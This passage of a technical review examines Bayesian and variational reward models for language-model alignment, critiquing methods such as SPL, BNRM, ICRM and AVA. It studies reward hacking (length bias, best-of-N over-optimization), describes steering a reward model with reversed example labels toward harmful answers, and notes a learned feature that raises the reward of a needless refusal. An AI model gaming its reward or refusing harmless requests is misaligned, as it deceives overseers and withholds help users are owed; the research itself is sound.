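where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Kim and Kim prove that an upper bound on the departure from mirrored predictions is lower for this flow than for an ordinary one with the same smoothness constants. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller departure, so the case for the split rests on the experiments.

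**Adaptive conditioning.** VPL appends $z$ to the embedding of the answer. SPL instead computes a scale and a shift from $z$ and applies them to each component of the embedding, so $z$ can change how strongly each feature of the answer counts. Kim and Kim write that this reduces the influence of $z$ when the user's preferences are uncertain. But the decoder receives only a draw of $z$, not its variance, so it has no direct measure of that uncertainty.

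### Accuracy, active units and cost

The next table shows the percentage of choices each method predicts correctly at a KL weight of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, with active units in brackets.

| Data and model | Single reward | VPL | SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two types, Llama 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 (88%) | 63.3 (93%) |
| Two types, Llama 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 (91%) | 63.7 (97%) |
| Four types, Llama 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 (0%) | 61.6 (82%) |
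| Four types, Llama 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 (0%) | 62.2 (96%) |

SPL kept at least 70% of its units active at every tested KL weight. Its training took less than 2% longer than VPL's. On the four-type data with the 8-billion-parameter model, SPL took 23.9 hours on one GPU and used 11.8 GB of memory, compared with 23.8 hours and 11.4 GB for VPL.

SPL improves on the single reward by four to five points with four types, but by only about one point with two. Neither SPL nor VPL had collapsed at this weight with two types, so something else must be limiting personalization. There may be less to gain from personalization in this data. In Poddar and colleagues' two-type dataset, the users disagreed on every pair, and a single reward scored about 50%. Kim and Kim's single reward scores 62%, so their version probably includes many pairs on which both types agree. Their datasets also contain exactly 30,839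 samples for each type, whether there are two types or four, which would be unlikely if they had kept only pairs on which the types disagree.

The comparison does not include a model that received the true type as an input, which would show how much accuracy there was to gain. The types are also artificial, because each simulated user applies only one of GPT-4's scores. Real people mix such criteria and change their minds, so the results don't establish that SPL would infer their preferences correctly.

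Kim and Kim also tried the parts of SPL separately, using the 8-billion-parameter model on the four-type data.

| Parts added to VPL | Accuracy | Active units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirrored means | 57.2 | 0% |
| Conditioning | 57.0 | 0% |
| Mirrored means and conditioning | 56.9 | 0% |
| Split flow | 59.1 | 11% |
| Split flow and mirrored means | 62.1 | 94% |
| Split flow and conditioning | 62.1 | 93% |
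| All three | 62.2 | 96% |

Here the split flow is essential, and adding either of the other parts gives nearly the full gain. The mirrored-means loss matters more with the smaller model, where removing it lowers accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. Kim and Kim attribute the flow's benefit to its richer posterior. But the flow's shift also depends on $c_d$, which gives information about the user's choices a second route into $z$. Adding $c_d$ to the mean of an ordinary Gaussian would test whether the benefit comes from this route or from the shape of the distribution.

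VPL with an ordinary flow reached 58.7% accuracy with the larger model, so flexibility alone helps little. More flexibility can even lower accuracy slightly, as it did when the flow had four steps instead of two.

Conditioning was important when the data was noisy. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preference pairs, SPL with the smaller model still scored 61.4% with conditioning, but only 58.1% without it. More than 80% of units were active in both cases.

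When each user had two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, SPL's accuracy with the smaller model fell to 58.1%, just 1.2 points above the single reward.

### Whether reversed choices should reverse the mean

Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a choice has the same effect on the likelihood as reversing the sign of the reward difference. If the prior is symmetric and the decoder gives opposite reward differences for $z$ and $-z$, reversing all of a user's choices therefore produces a mirror image of the original exact posterior. These are natural assumptions for Pets, where Kim and Kim observed the pattern. The encoder's input consists only of comparisons between cats and dogs, so reversing a dog lover's choices produces a cat lover, and the dataset contains both.

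It is less natural when people share some preferences. Suppose everyone sees a quality difference of 2 in favour of answer A, and personal taste adds $z$ to it, with a standard normal prior on $z$. Most people would choose A, so that choice moves the posterior mean of $z$ only to 0.14. Choosing B is surprising and moves it much further, to −0.74.

SPL's loss doesn't depend on the size of the posterior means, but with several tastes, reversing a user's choices may not exactly reverse the direction of the mean vector. If we add a second pair in which B's quality is higher by 2 and an independent taste adds to A's reward, a person who chooses A both times has posterior means of 0.14 and 0.74 for the two tastes. Reversing both choices changes the means to −0.74 and −0.14. The cosine between these vectors is −0.36, but the loss is lowest at −1, so it penalizes the exact posterior for this user.

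The same issue arises with four types. Reversing the choices of a user who values helpfulness produces a user who prefers unhelpful answers, unlike any type in the data. Accuracy rose even though 1,024 components leave plenty of room to represent such users. Such users could still matter for a policy trained as in VPL, which draws $z$ from the prior, because some draws may represent people who want bad answers. Kim and Kim's proposed policy training avoids this by drawing $z$ from actual users' posteriors.

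VRF, by Lee and colleagues, does not assume symmetry. Its user weights cannot be negative, so it can represent a user with opposite preferences only if the shared basis rewards happen to include opposite styles.

### Competing explanations

Several studies of variational autoencoders attribute collapse to the model rather than its training. Wang (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proves that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the data are equally likely under every value of the latent variable. A reward of the form $g(x, y) + h(x, z)$, for prompt $x$, answer $y$ and latent variable $z$, meets this condition. The term $h(x, z)$ is the same for both answers and cancels in every comparison, so the feedback cannot reveal $z$. To prevent collapse, Wang proposes a decoder that guarantees a different distribution of data for each value of the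 latent variable.

The federated version of VPL has a related weakness, at least in its published formula, where $z$ shifts the scores of options A and B by amounts that don't depend on their content. If the answers are in random order, these shifts can't help predict anyone's preferences, so ignoring $z$ would be the right solution.

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) shows that, in linear autoencoders, the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the exact log evidence, and that collapse can occur even when training maximizes the exact log evidence. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for collapse, which occurs when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. This threshold is for continuous data rather than comparisons,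 but by analogy, a preference model would collapse when users differ too little compared with the randomness of their choices.

Other explanations concern training. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives* (2020) lists noisy gradient estimates, a loose bound, and models that don't specify the role of the latent variable as immediate causes. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* argues that the encoder falls behind the decoder early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore the encoder's output. It proposes updating the encoder more often than the decoder at the start.

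A training failure explains Kim and Kim's results better than a high KL penalty does. Even if the KL divergence were 1,000, about one unit per component of $z$, a weight of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ would reduce the penalty to 0.003. By comparison, raising accuracy from 57% to 62% would improve the log-likelihood by roughly 0.02, if each model is equally confident in all its predictions. The actual weight was probably even lower, because it rises from zero on a schedule with a period of 10,000 steps, and the listed settings imply only about 3,500 steps of training.

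Even a tiny KL term can explain why the encoder drifts to the prior after the decoder has stopped using $z$. The optimizer, AdamW, divides the gradient by its recent size, so a small gradient can still have a large effect when no other gradient opposes it.

Two results also contradict simple versions of the explanation that the KL penalty causes the collapse. On the two-type data, VPL had no active units at the lowest KL weight and many at a higher one. On the four-type data, giving VPL fewer comparisons per user raised its share of active units from 0% to 31%, though its accuracy did not improve. A run with a KL weight of exactly zero, as in Poddar and colleagues' original UltraFeedback-P experiments, would help separate the causes, because nothing would pull the encoder towards the prior.

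Lee and colleagues attribute VPL's collapse to inferring each user's preferences from sparse feedback, in isolation from other users. But SPL avoided collapse without using any more information from other users at prediction time than VPL did.

### General remedies

*λ-VAE* (2026) lists the usual remedies for autoencoders, including changing the KL weight, using a richer family of posteriors, and matching the average posterior over all inputs to the prior. Changing the KL weight further would help little in Kim and Kim's setting, where they had already tried three very small values. A richer posterior helped only a little until they combined it with the structure of reversed choices.

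Another approach is to reward the model for using the latent variable. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a latent-reconstruction loss, which doesn't require a special decoder like Wang's. PEMIRL's extra training term has a similar purpose. Song, Kim and Lee also define collapse locally, for individual data points. A local measure would be useful for preferences, because an encoder might distinguish the common types of user and still give everyone with a rare taste the same output.

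The federated version of VPL caps the encoder's variance. If the cap is 0.25, for example, the KL divergence of each component is at least 0.32, so the encoder can no longer reduce it to zero by copying the prior. The encoder can still output the same mean for everyone, so an additional loss assigns each device to one of several well-separated points and pulls its $z$ towards that point. The resulting plots show distinct clusters where ordinary VPL shows one. But this loss would separate the devices even if their assignments had nothing to do with taste, so only better predictions for individual users can show that the clusters are meaningful.

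Researchers use "posterior collapse" for more than one problem. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the term for VPL runs on two simulated robot tasks in which the latent means became "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. An encoder that has collapsed to the prior still produces valid numbers, and the remedies above are not designed for numerical errors.

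## Language models used as the inference network

VPL's encoder is a small network that takes embeddings from a frozen language model as input. Three other methods train the language model itself as the inference network, so that its last layers output the parameters of a posterior. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents BNRM, which builds an answer's reward from many non-negative parts. The ICRM, by Hong and colleagues, takes example comparisons in its prompt. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* adapts AVRIL to text as Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA).

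| | BNRM | ICRM | AVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent variable | Strength of each feature in an answer, and the weight of each feature | Probability that one answer beats another | Reward of each token |
| Network input | Prompt and answer | Example comparisons, prompt and answer | Text up to and including the token |
| Prior | Exponential with mean 1 | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Standard normal |
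| Can new feedback change the posterior without retraining? | No | Yes | No |

### Rewards built from non-negative parts

BNRM assumes that preferences arise in four steps:

1. For each of 1,024 features, draw a global weight $\Phi_j$ from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which is the exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. For each answer, draw a strength $\theta_j$ for every feature from the same distribution.
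3. Compute the reward $r = \sum_j \theta_j \Phi_j$.
4. Let a judge compare two answers under the Bradley–Terry model.

An answer with strength 2 on a feature of weight 0.5 and strength 1 on a feature of weight 0.1 has a reward of 1.1. No feature can lower a reward, so the model can only limit the effect of an unwanted feature by giving it a weight near zero.

The approximate posterior of each strength is a Weibull distribution, whose shape $k$ and scale $c$ the language model computes from the prompt and the answer. The Weibull resembles the gamma distribution but is much easier to reparameterize. The program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

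$$\theta = c\,\big(-\ln(1-u)\big)^{1/k}.$$

With $k = 2$ and $c = 2$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a strength of 1.67. The global weights have Weibull posteriors too, with parameters that don't depend on the answer. Training maximizes a weighted ELBO, averaged over pairs with a winner $w$ and a loser $l$:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big), \qquad \eta = 10^{-5}.$$

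The same $\eta$ has very different effects on the two KL terms. All pairs share the global weights, so with 40,000 pairs and an averaged likelihood, the KL term for these weights should be multiplied by 1/40,000, or $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, under Bayes' rule. Duan and colleagues chose a value reasonably close to this, if the program sums the divergence over features. But each answer has its own feature strengths, so the KL term for these strengths should have full weight. For this term, $\eta$ is too small by a factor of 100,000, and the prior has almost no influence on how uncertain the model is about an answer's features.

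### Where the sparsity comes from

Duan and colleagues want few features to be active in any one answer, and few to have a substantial global weight. They write that the KL terms enforce this sparsity. With their prior, the formula implies the opposite. The part of the KL divergence that depends on a Weibull's mean $m$ is

$$m - 1 - \ln m,$$

which is zero at $m = 1$ and grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero. The penalty therefore pulls every feature towards a strength of 1 and resists switching any of them off. (The paper's pseudocode has the divergence in the other direction, but that version also becomes infinite as the scale goes to zero.) The sparsity must come from elsewhere, most likely from the ReLU function in the encoder, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Three of the features with the largest global weights have weights of only about 0.03, and at that value the penalty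 is 2.5 per feature. A larger $\eta$ would make the model less sparse.

The features are partly interpretable. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe each feature from the answers that activated it most strongly. One feature responds to step-by-step instructions and another to very short answers. A third responds to badly handled safety questions, and its strongest example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. This third feature has a positive global weight (0.0302, slightly above the other two), so it raises the refusal's reward.

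Duan and colleagues also trained BNRM with other random seeds, another base model and another dataset. They report that seven families of features reappear in all settings, but their table shows only four of the seven in every run. In one run, the same feature appears under both safety refusals and compliance with unsafe requests, so the features are not cleanly separated.

### Evidence on reward hacking

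Reward hacking occurs when a policy finds answers that score highly without being better. One common way is to write longer answers, because people often prefer them and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.123 for BNRM.

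Accuracy on those questions improved much less, from 33.6% to about 36%. Both models still score the worse answer higher most of the time, so reducing the correlation with length solved only a small part of the problem. BNRM gained 3.1 points overall on RM-Bench, almost all of it from the safety questions, where accuracy rose by 11.4 points. The average gain on chat, mathematics and code was 0.4 points.

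BNRM's lead over the ordinary model was larger on other tests. The table shows accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The other three columns show accuracy on different data. InfoRM, an earlier reward model, also uses a variational objective, in its case to limit how much information about the answer reaches the reward.

| Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
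| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Average of three Bradley–Terry models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM beat the Bradley–Terry model by 5 to 13 points. It beat InfoRM by at most 4 points, and scored slightly below it on HHH Alignment. When Duan and colleagues applied BNRM to an already strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, the model's RewardBench score rose only from 93.1 to 93.6.

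Best-of-$N$ sampling tests reward hacking more directly. A language model writes $N$ answers, the reward model picks one, and a stronger "gold" reward model scores the choice. As $N$ grows, the choice depends more on the reward model's errors. Duan and colleagues increased $N$ to 405. With Gemma 2 2B, the Bradley–Terry model gave its own choices the highest scores of the three models tested, while the gold model rated those choices lowest. BNRM's choices received the highest gold scores. The gold model is itself a reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share some of the smaller models' biases.

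Duan and colleagues then tuned two language models with reinforcement learning, using BNRM as the reward model, and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the untuned models, but the averages they print for the untuned models do not match the individual benchmark scores. Recomputed from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. With the second language model, four of the five rival reward models produced a higher average than BNRM.

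Most of the first gain comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. One pass over 20,000 general instructions can hardly have added that many facts to the model. More likely, the model already contained the facts, and training changed its answers to a form that is scored as correct.

Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and also preferred the tuned model, choosing its answer 51% of the time and the untuned model's 31% of the time, with ties in the rest. This shows that training on BNRM's reward helped, but not that it helped more than an ordinary reward model would have, because the experts did not judge answers from a model trained with one.

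### What the BNRM ablations leave open

The only ablation of the Bayesian part varies $\eta$. At $10^{-6}$, the weakest setting overall, BNRM scored 72.7 on RewardBench, compared with 72.5 in the main results and 64.5 for the Bradley–Terry model. BNRM's lead on that benchmark therefore does not depend on strong regularization towards the prior.

BNRM's advantage over the baselines could come from its extra layers, non-negative features or random noise during training, and no experiment removes these one at a time. BNRM was also trained with a higher learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ compared with $10^{-5}$ for the baselines. This may help explain why it passed 71.75% validation accuracy within a quarter of an epoch, while most baselines had difficulty reaching that level after one and a half epochs. Extra computation does not explain the advantage, since training an 8-billion-parameter model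 took 11.86 hours with BNRM instead of 11.70.

Comparing BNRM with a deterministic network that has the same layers, non-negative outputs and learning rate would separate the effect of sparsity from that of Bayesian inference. If the two were equally accurate, the posterior would be unnecessary for accuracy. The posterior might still be useful as a measure of uncertainty, but Duan and colleagues do not test whether BNRM's wide posteriors correspond to larger errors.

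*VRM* has a similar gap, since no experiment removes the KL terms or the sampling, so its improvement over a plain reward model could come from the network's structure. VRM has two latent variables. The one for the prompt has a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of proportions) and represents the relative importance of objectives such as honesty and helpfulness. The one for the prompt and answer is Gaussian. On a cleaned version of its training dataset, VRM was 92.4% accurate and a plain reward model 89.0%. VRM also trains on separate scores for each objective, but removing them barely changed its accuracy, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

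### A Beta posterior from examples in the prompt

BNRM needs more training when people's standards change, whereas the ICRM needs only different examples. The ICRM's latent variable is $z$, the probability that answer A is better than answer B by the standard that the examples illustrate. The network reads the examples together with one answer at a time, and outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$ for each. These determine a Beta distribution:

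$$\mu = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \tau = 1 + \ln(1+e^{s_A}) + \ln(1+e^{s_B}), \qquad q(z) = \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big).$$

The mean $\mu$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. With $\mu = 0.75$, the standard deviation is 0.19 at a concentration of $\tau = 4$ and 0.07 at $\tau = 40$.

A Beta distribution is the natural choice because it is conjugate to win-or-lose data, meaning that the posterior is again a Beta distribution. With a uniform prior, $a$ wins and $b$ losses give $\mathrm{Beta}(1+a, 1+b)$. Here, however, nobody has compared A with B before the network makes its prediction. The examples concern other prompts, and there is no simple formula for what they imply about this pair. The network has to learn that relation in training, where it minimizes

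$$-\mathbb E_q[\log z] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big)$$

for pairs in which A won, with $N$ examples in the prompt. The best concentration is the $2 + N/\lambda$ that Hong and colleagues derive. If A wins a share $p$ of the time for a given input, the whole optimal distribution is

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(1 + pn,\ 1 + (1-p)n\big), \qquad n = N/\lambda.$$

This is the posterior that Bayes' rule would give after $n$ direct comparisons of A with B. For $p = 0.75$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in most of the experiments, the optimum is:

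| Examples in the prompt | Equivalent direct comparisons | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 160 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The examples can change $p$, and with it the mean, but the concentration depends only on how many examples there are.

### Steering with examples

Hong and colleagues tested steering by reversing the labels in the prompt's examples to favour harmful or dishonest answers. With enough of these examples, the ICRM's choices matched the reversed standard on up to 89% of new pairs. Hong and colleagues don't mention training on reversed labels, so this ability probably draws on what the language model learned in pretraining. Because the ability is also a risk, they recommend restricting who can supply examples.

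When the prompt mixed examples that favour answering harmless questions with examples that favour refusing dangerous ones, the model's behaviour was between what each kind produced alone. A larger share of examples that favour answering made the model better at recognizing good answers and worse at recognizing good refusals.

The ICRM needs many examples to match a conventional reward model on ordinary accuracy. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench. The Bradley–Terry model was trained on the same preference data but has 8 billion parameters, compared with the ICRM's 4 billion.

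| Model | No examples | 1 example | 8 examples | 64 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 70.2 | 69.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| ICRM | | 60.5 | 67.6 | 70.8 |

With 64 examples, the ICRM scores 0.6 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model does with none, but this gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.0 between the ICRM's runs. The Bradley–Terry model was trained without examples and does worse when its prompt includes them. With only one example, the ICRM is unreliable, and its accuracy on chat questions has a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

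### Whether the prior or the examples did the work

Hong and colleagues ran the ablation that is missing for BNRM. They trained four models: a Bradley–Terry model with examples in its prompt, the ICRM without the KL term, the ICRM with a fixed KL weight of 0.1, and the full ICRM with a KL weight of $\lambda/N$. They then reversed between 0% and 100% of the labels in the prompt and measured how much the share of reversed choices differed from the share of reversed labels. The table shows the average difference on a safety dataset; lower is better.

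| Training objective | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Beta distribution, no KL term | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, fixed KL weight | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta distribution, KL weight $\lambda/N$ | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Choosing at random would give 0.27, and neither examples alone nor a Beta output without a prior did much better. The improvement came from adding the KL term. The fixed weight worked better with 4 examples, and the decreasing weight worked better with 32.

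This is the clearest evidence among the three methods that a term from the ELBO helps, but the reason may have little to do with posteriors. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the best mean is $(1 + 10p)/12$. Label smoothing, which trains an ordinary classifier as if a small fraction of labels were wrong, has the same optimum when that fraction is 1/12. A comparison with a Bradley–Terry model that uses examples and label smoothing would show whether the Beta distribution adds anything.

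The measure is also questionable because it rewards a model for dividing its choices in proportion to the labels, which is useful for representing a mixed group but is not the same as having accurate probabilities. Suppose that 30% of the labels in the prompt are reversed at random. A good Bayesian would infer that the judge follows the usual standard but makes errors, give the usual choice a probability of about 70%, and rank every pair accordingly. Its error at this setting would be 0.3 because none of its choices would be reversed. A model that always followed the majority of the examples would have an average error of about 0.18 across all settings, worse than the ICRM. The measure also does not use $\tau$, so it provides no evidence about the width of the posterior.

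### Confidence as part of the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for a single answer, but the ICRM's posterior describes a pair of answers. Hong and colleagues therefore score an answer by multiplying its two outputs, $\ln(1+e^s) \times u$, which they call a heuristic. They used this score to train a small language model on mathematics, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The trained model solved 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.4% after training on a Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4% after training on a program that checks the final answer. But with $\lambda = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, the ICRM's result was 50.2%, so the advantage depends on $\lambda$, which has no obvious correct value.

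Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change any preference probability, but it can change which answer has the higher product of utility and confidence. If answer A has utility 1 and confidence 2, and B has utility 1.5 and confidence 1, A scores 2 and B scores 1.5. Subtracting 3 from both utilities changes the scores to −4 for A and −1.5 for B. An arbitrary offset in the network can therefore affect which answer the policy learns to prefer.

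Hong and colleagues write that their objective prevents over-optimization of the reward model because the optimal mean is always below 1. With 16 examples and $\lambda = 0.1$, this mean is at most 161/162, which limits the difference in utility to $\ln 161 \approx 5.1$. That limit applies to the optimum on training pairs. Reward hacking usually involves answers unlike any in the training data, and the proof does not bound their utility.

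### A reward for every token

In AVA, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each token has its own reward. A shared language model has one output head for the mean and standard deviation of that reward and another for the value of every possible next token. AVRIL's consistency term links the outputs of the two heads. Adding a given token to a text always leads to the same next state, which removes one difficulty.

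AVA can learn from good answers alone or from pairs. For pairs, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* derives a term $\log\big(1 - p(\text{rejected} \mid R)\big)$, but its training objective uses $-\log p(\text{rejected})$ instead. An answer of a few dozen tokens can easily have a probability of $10^{-20}$. The derived term is then practically zero and has almost no effect on training, whereas its replacement is about 46 and keeps growing as the probability falls. The objective for pairs is therefore even further from an ELBO than AVRIL's. It also includes a term that directly raises the mean reward of the preferred answer's last token above that of the rejected answer's last token.

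The paper tests AVA on three preference datasets (harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries), each with two small language models, GPT-2 and BART. The averages below are over the six results. The Preference Transformer, a competing method, also gives rewards to intermediate steps and weights them by attention.

| Version | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 65.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 66.9 |
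| AVA, trained on pairs | 69.3 |
| Without attention weights on the rewards | 66.6 |
| Without initial values from the pretrained model | 65.4 |
| Without the prior and the consistency term | 64.8 |
| AVA, trained only on preferred answers | 66.8 |

AVA's lead over the Bradley–Terry model ranges from 0.3 points on harmlessness with GPT-2 to 7.3 on helpfulness with BART. Removing the prior and the consistency term lowers the score by 4.5 points, the largest drop in the table, which is some evidence that the inverse-reinforcement-learning part helps. But the two terms are removed together, and the consistency term would also make sense without a posterior, as a squared error between the implied reward and a single predicted reward. Removing the attention weights or the pretrained values, neither of which is Bayesian, lowers the score by 2.7 and 3.9 points respectively.

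Even these comparisons are uncertain. On five of the six tests, the version without attention weights has the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as a version without the extra term for the last token. The version trained only on preferred answers matches another ablation equally closely. Different training objectives would be unlikely to produce such close agreement, so some rows probably contain copied results.

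AVA's advantage almost disappeared in reinforcement learning. When policies trained on AVA's reward competed with policies trained on a Bradley–Terry reward, the AVA policies won 9.2% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost 9.1%, won 1.8% on helpfulness and lost 1.0%, and won 18.5% on summaries and lost 15.2%. The rest were ties. The paper reports neither variation between runs nor significance tests. It interprets the results as a reduction in reward hacking but doesn't track whether the learned reward keeps rising after the answers stop improving.

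## One forward pass compared with inference fitted to each case

A trained encoder produces an approximate posterior in one forward pass, but the approximation is usually somewhat worse than one fitted separately to each case. Whether the encoder is worth using depends on how much worse its approximation is, how many cases the training computation is spread over, and whether a few extra optimization steps per case can make up the difference.

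### Two gaps in one bound

For a given case, let $q_{\text{net}}$ be the distribution that the encoder outputs and $q^*$ the best distribution in the same family. The ELBO's shortfall from the log evidence then splits into two parts:

$$\log p(D) - \text{ELBO}(q_{\text{net}}) = \underbrace{\log p(D) - \text{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\text{ELBO}(q^*) - \text{ELBO}(q_{\text{net}})}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

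The approximation gap arises because the variational family is too simple, and the amortization gap arises because the network does not output the family's best member for each case. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) notes that the two gaps need different remedies. A richer family reduces the first, and better optimization for each case reduces the second.

Both gaps appear in the earlier examples. One appears in the encoder that averages a judge's choices, which outputs roughly $\mathcal N(1.3, 0.5)$ whether the judge has chosen A once or ten times. The other appears in the third row of the table, where an independent Gaussian is fitted directly to each of the separate rewards of A and B after four comparisons.

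| Case | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One choice of A, averaging encoder | 0.0001 | 0.53 |
| Ten choices of A, averaging encoder | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Four comparisons, independent Gaussians fitted directly | 0.10 | 0 |

A single Gaussian fits the reward difference almost perfectly, so nearly all the loss in the first two rows comes from the encoder. The loss in the third row comes from ignoring the correlation between the two rewards. This loss grows without limit as comparisons of A with B accumulate, and a larger network would not reduce it.

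In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer and colleagues (2018) measured the approximation and amortization gaps on images. On handwritten digits, each made up about half of the total gap. The amortization gap was larger on pictures of clothing, and much larger on small colour photographs. A larger encoder reduced the total gap, mainly by reducing the amortization gap.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible encoder generalizes worse, and that limiting its capacity can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting the training set. A small gap on the training data may therefore come with a large gap on new data. Papers on reward models mostly compare accuracy or returns, which reflect both gaps along with every other difference between two systems.

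### When one function can match separate fits

A shared function gives the same output for the same input, so it can match separate fits only if cases with the same input also have the same best distribution.

Margossian and Blei (2023) prove in *Amortized Variational Inference* that a shared function can reach the same optimum as factorized variational inference, which fits a separate distribution to each latent variable, only in simple hierarchical models. A modeller can check for this structure, in which each observation has its own latent variable and the cases are linked only through shared parameters. One of their examples where the gap cannot be closed is the hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends on the one before. The same observation can mean different things at two points in a sequence because the surrounding observations differ.

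If users are independent once the decoder is fixed, each person's own feedback contains everything the data reveal about their tastes. A sufficiently flexible user encoder that reads all of that feedback could therefore match inference fitted separately to each user. If tastes drift from month to month and the encoder reads only the latest month, two people with identical recent choices but different histories get the same posterior. Margossian and Blei show that giving the inference function more input can improve its solution in a broader class of models.

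The averaging encoder fails for a similar reason, since it discards the number of choices. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) calls the resulting loss a conditioning gap. The encoder must give the same compromise posterior to cases that differ only in the missing information, and neither a richer variational family nor a larger network can prevent this.

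In VPL, by Poddar and colleagues, the encoder reads some of a person's choices and the decoder predicts another, which is deliberately withheld from the encoder. Inference fitted separately to each case could reach a higher ELBO by using the withheld choice, so closing the gap in ELBO would defeat the purpose of the training.

A reward encoder takes the state or answer itself as input. If every state has a distinct input, a large enough network could in principle output the best independent Gaussian for each one, even though one comparison can involve many states. The approximation gap from ignoring correlations would remain.

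### How many cases repay the training

Suppose that training the encoder costs $T$, a separate fit costs $c_{\text{fit}}$ per case, and one forward pass costs $c_{\text{pass}}$. Amortization saves computation once the number of cases exceeds

$$n^* = \frac{T}{c_{\text{fit}} - c_{\text{pass}}}.$$

$T$ should include only the training that separate fits would not need. The formula also assumes that amortized inference and separate fits are similarly accurate, and the count starts again whenever the encoder has to be retrained.

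Lee and colleagues found that VRF took 0.6 milliseconds to compute a new user's weights and VPL took 0.2. Three methods that find the weights by gradient descent took 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would need less than ten minutes, while the slowest gradient-descent method would need more than 30 hours.

Training VRF with its smallest language model took 80.8 minutes on PRISM. The first row of the table attributes all of that time to the encoder. This overstates $T$, because the rival methods also have to learn their basis rewards. The second row assumes that the encoder added only five minutes.

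| Training time charged to VRF's encoder | Users needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| 80.8 minutes | 43,000 to 59,000 |
| 5 minutes (assumed) | 2,600 to 3,600 |

PRISM has 623 new users. At that scale, a saving of a tenth of a second each adds up to about a minute.

The timing comparison also excludes the slowest step. Before any of these methods can estimate a user's weights, a language model has to process the user's comparisons, and a new PRISM user has about ten, or twenty answers. Lee and colleagues count that time separately, and they report 20.1 minutes for inference with the smallest model. If that covers all 1,246 old and new users once, it is about a second per user, and fitting the weights by gradient descent would add roughly a tenth to that. Estimating the weights 150 times faster can therefore make little difference to the total time.

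### A faster training run is a different saving

Baur and colleagues timed the training of MAVRL's reward model rather than a forward pass. On three small grids, one training run took 4.5 to 4.9 seconds, compared with 154 to 156 seconds for MCMC on identical hardware. They report that MAVRL's policies earned comparable or higher returns.

MAVRL spends these roughly 4.6 seconds on training, not on a forward pass through a trained network. If a supervisor adds one more comparison, MAVRL has to train again, just as the sampler has to run again. MAVRL takes less time than the sampler even on the first feedback dataset, but each dataset needs its own training run, so the training time is never spread across datasets.

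Most of this saving probably comes from avoiding the inner loop, which ordinary variational inference could avoid too. For a 10-by-10 grid whose reward depends only on the square, an optimizer could directly fit the 100 means and 100 variances. The encoder is more useful when there are too many states to list. In LunarLander, MAVRL took 46.5 seconds, and Baur and colleagues describe MCMC as intractable there.

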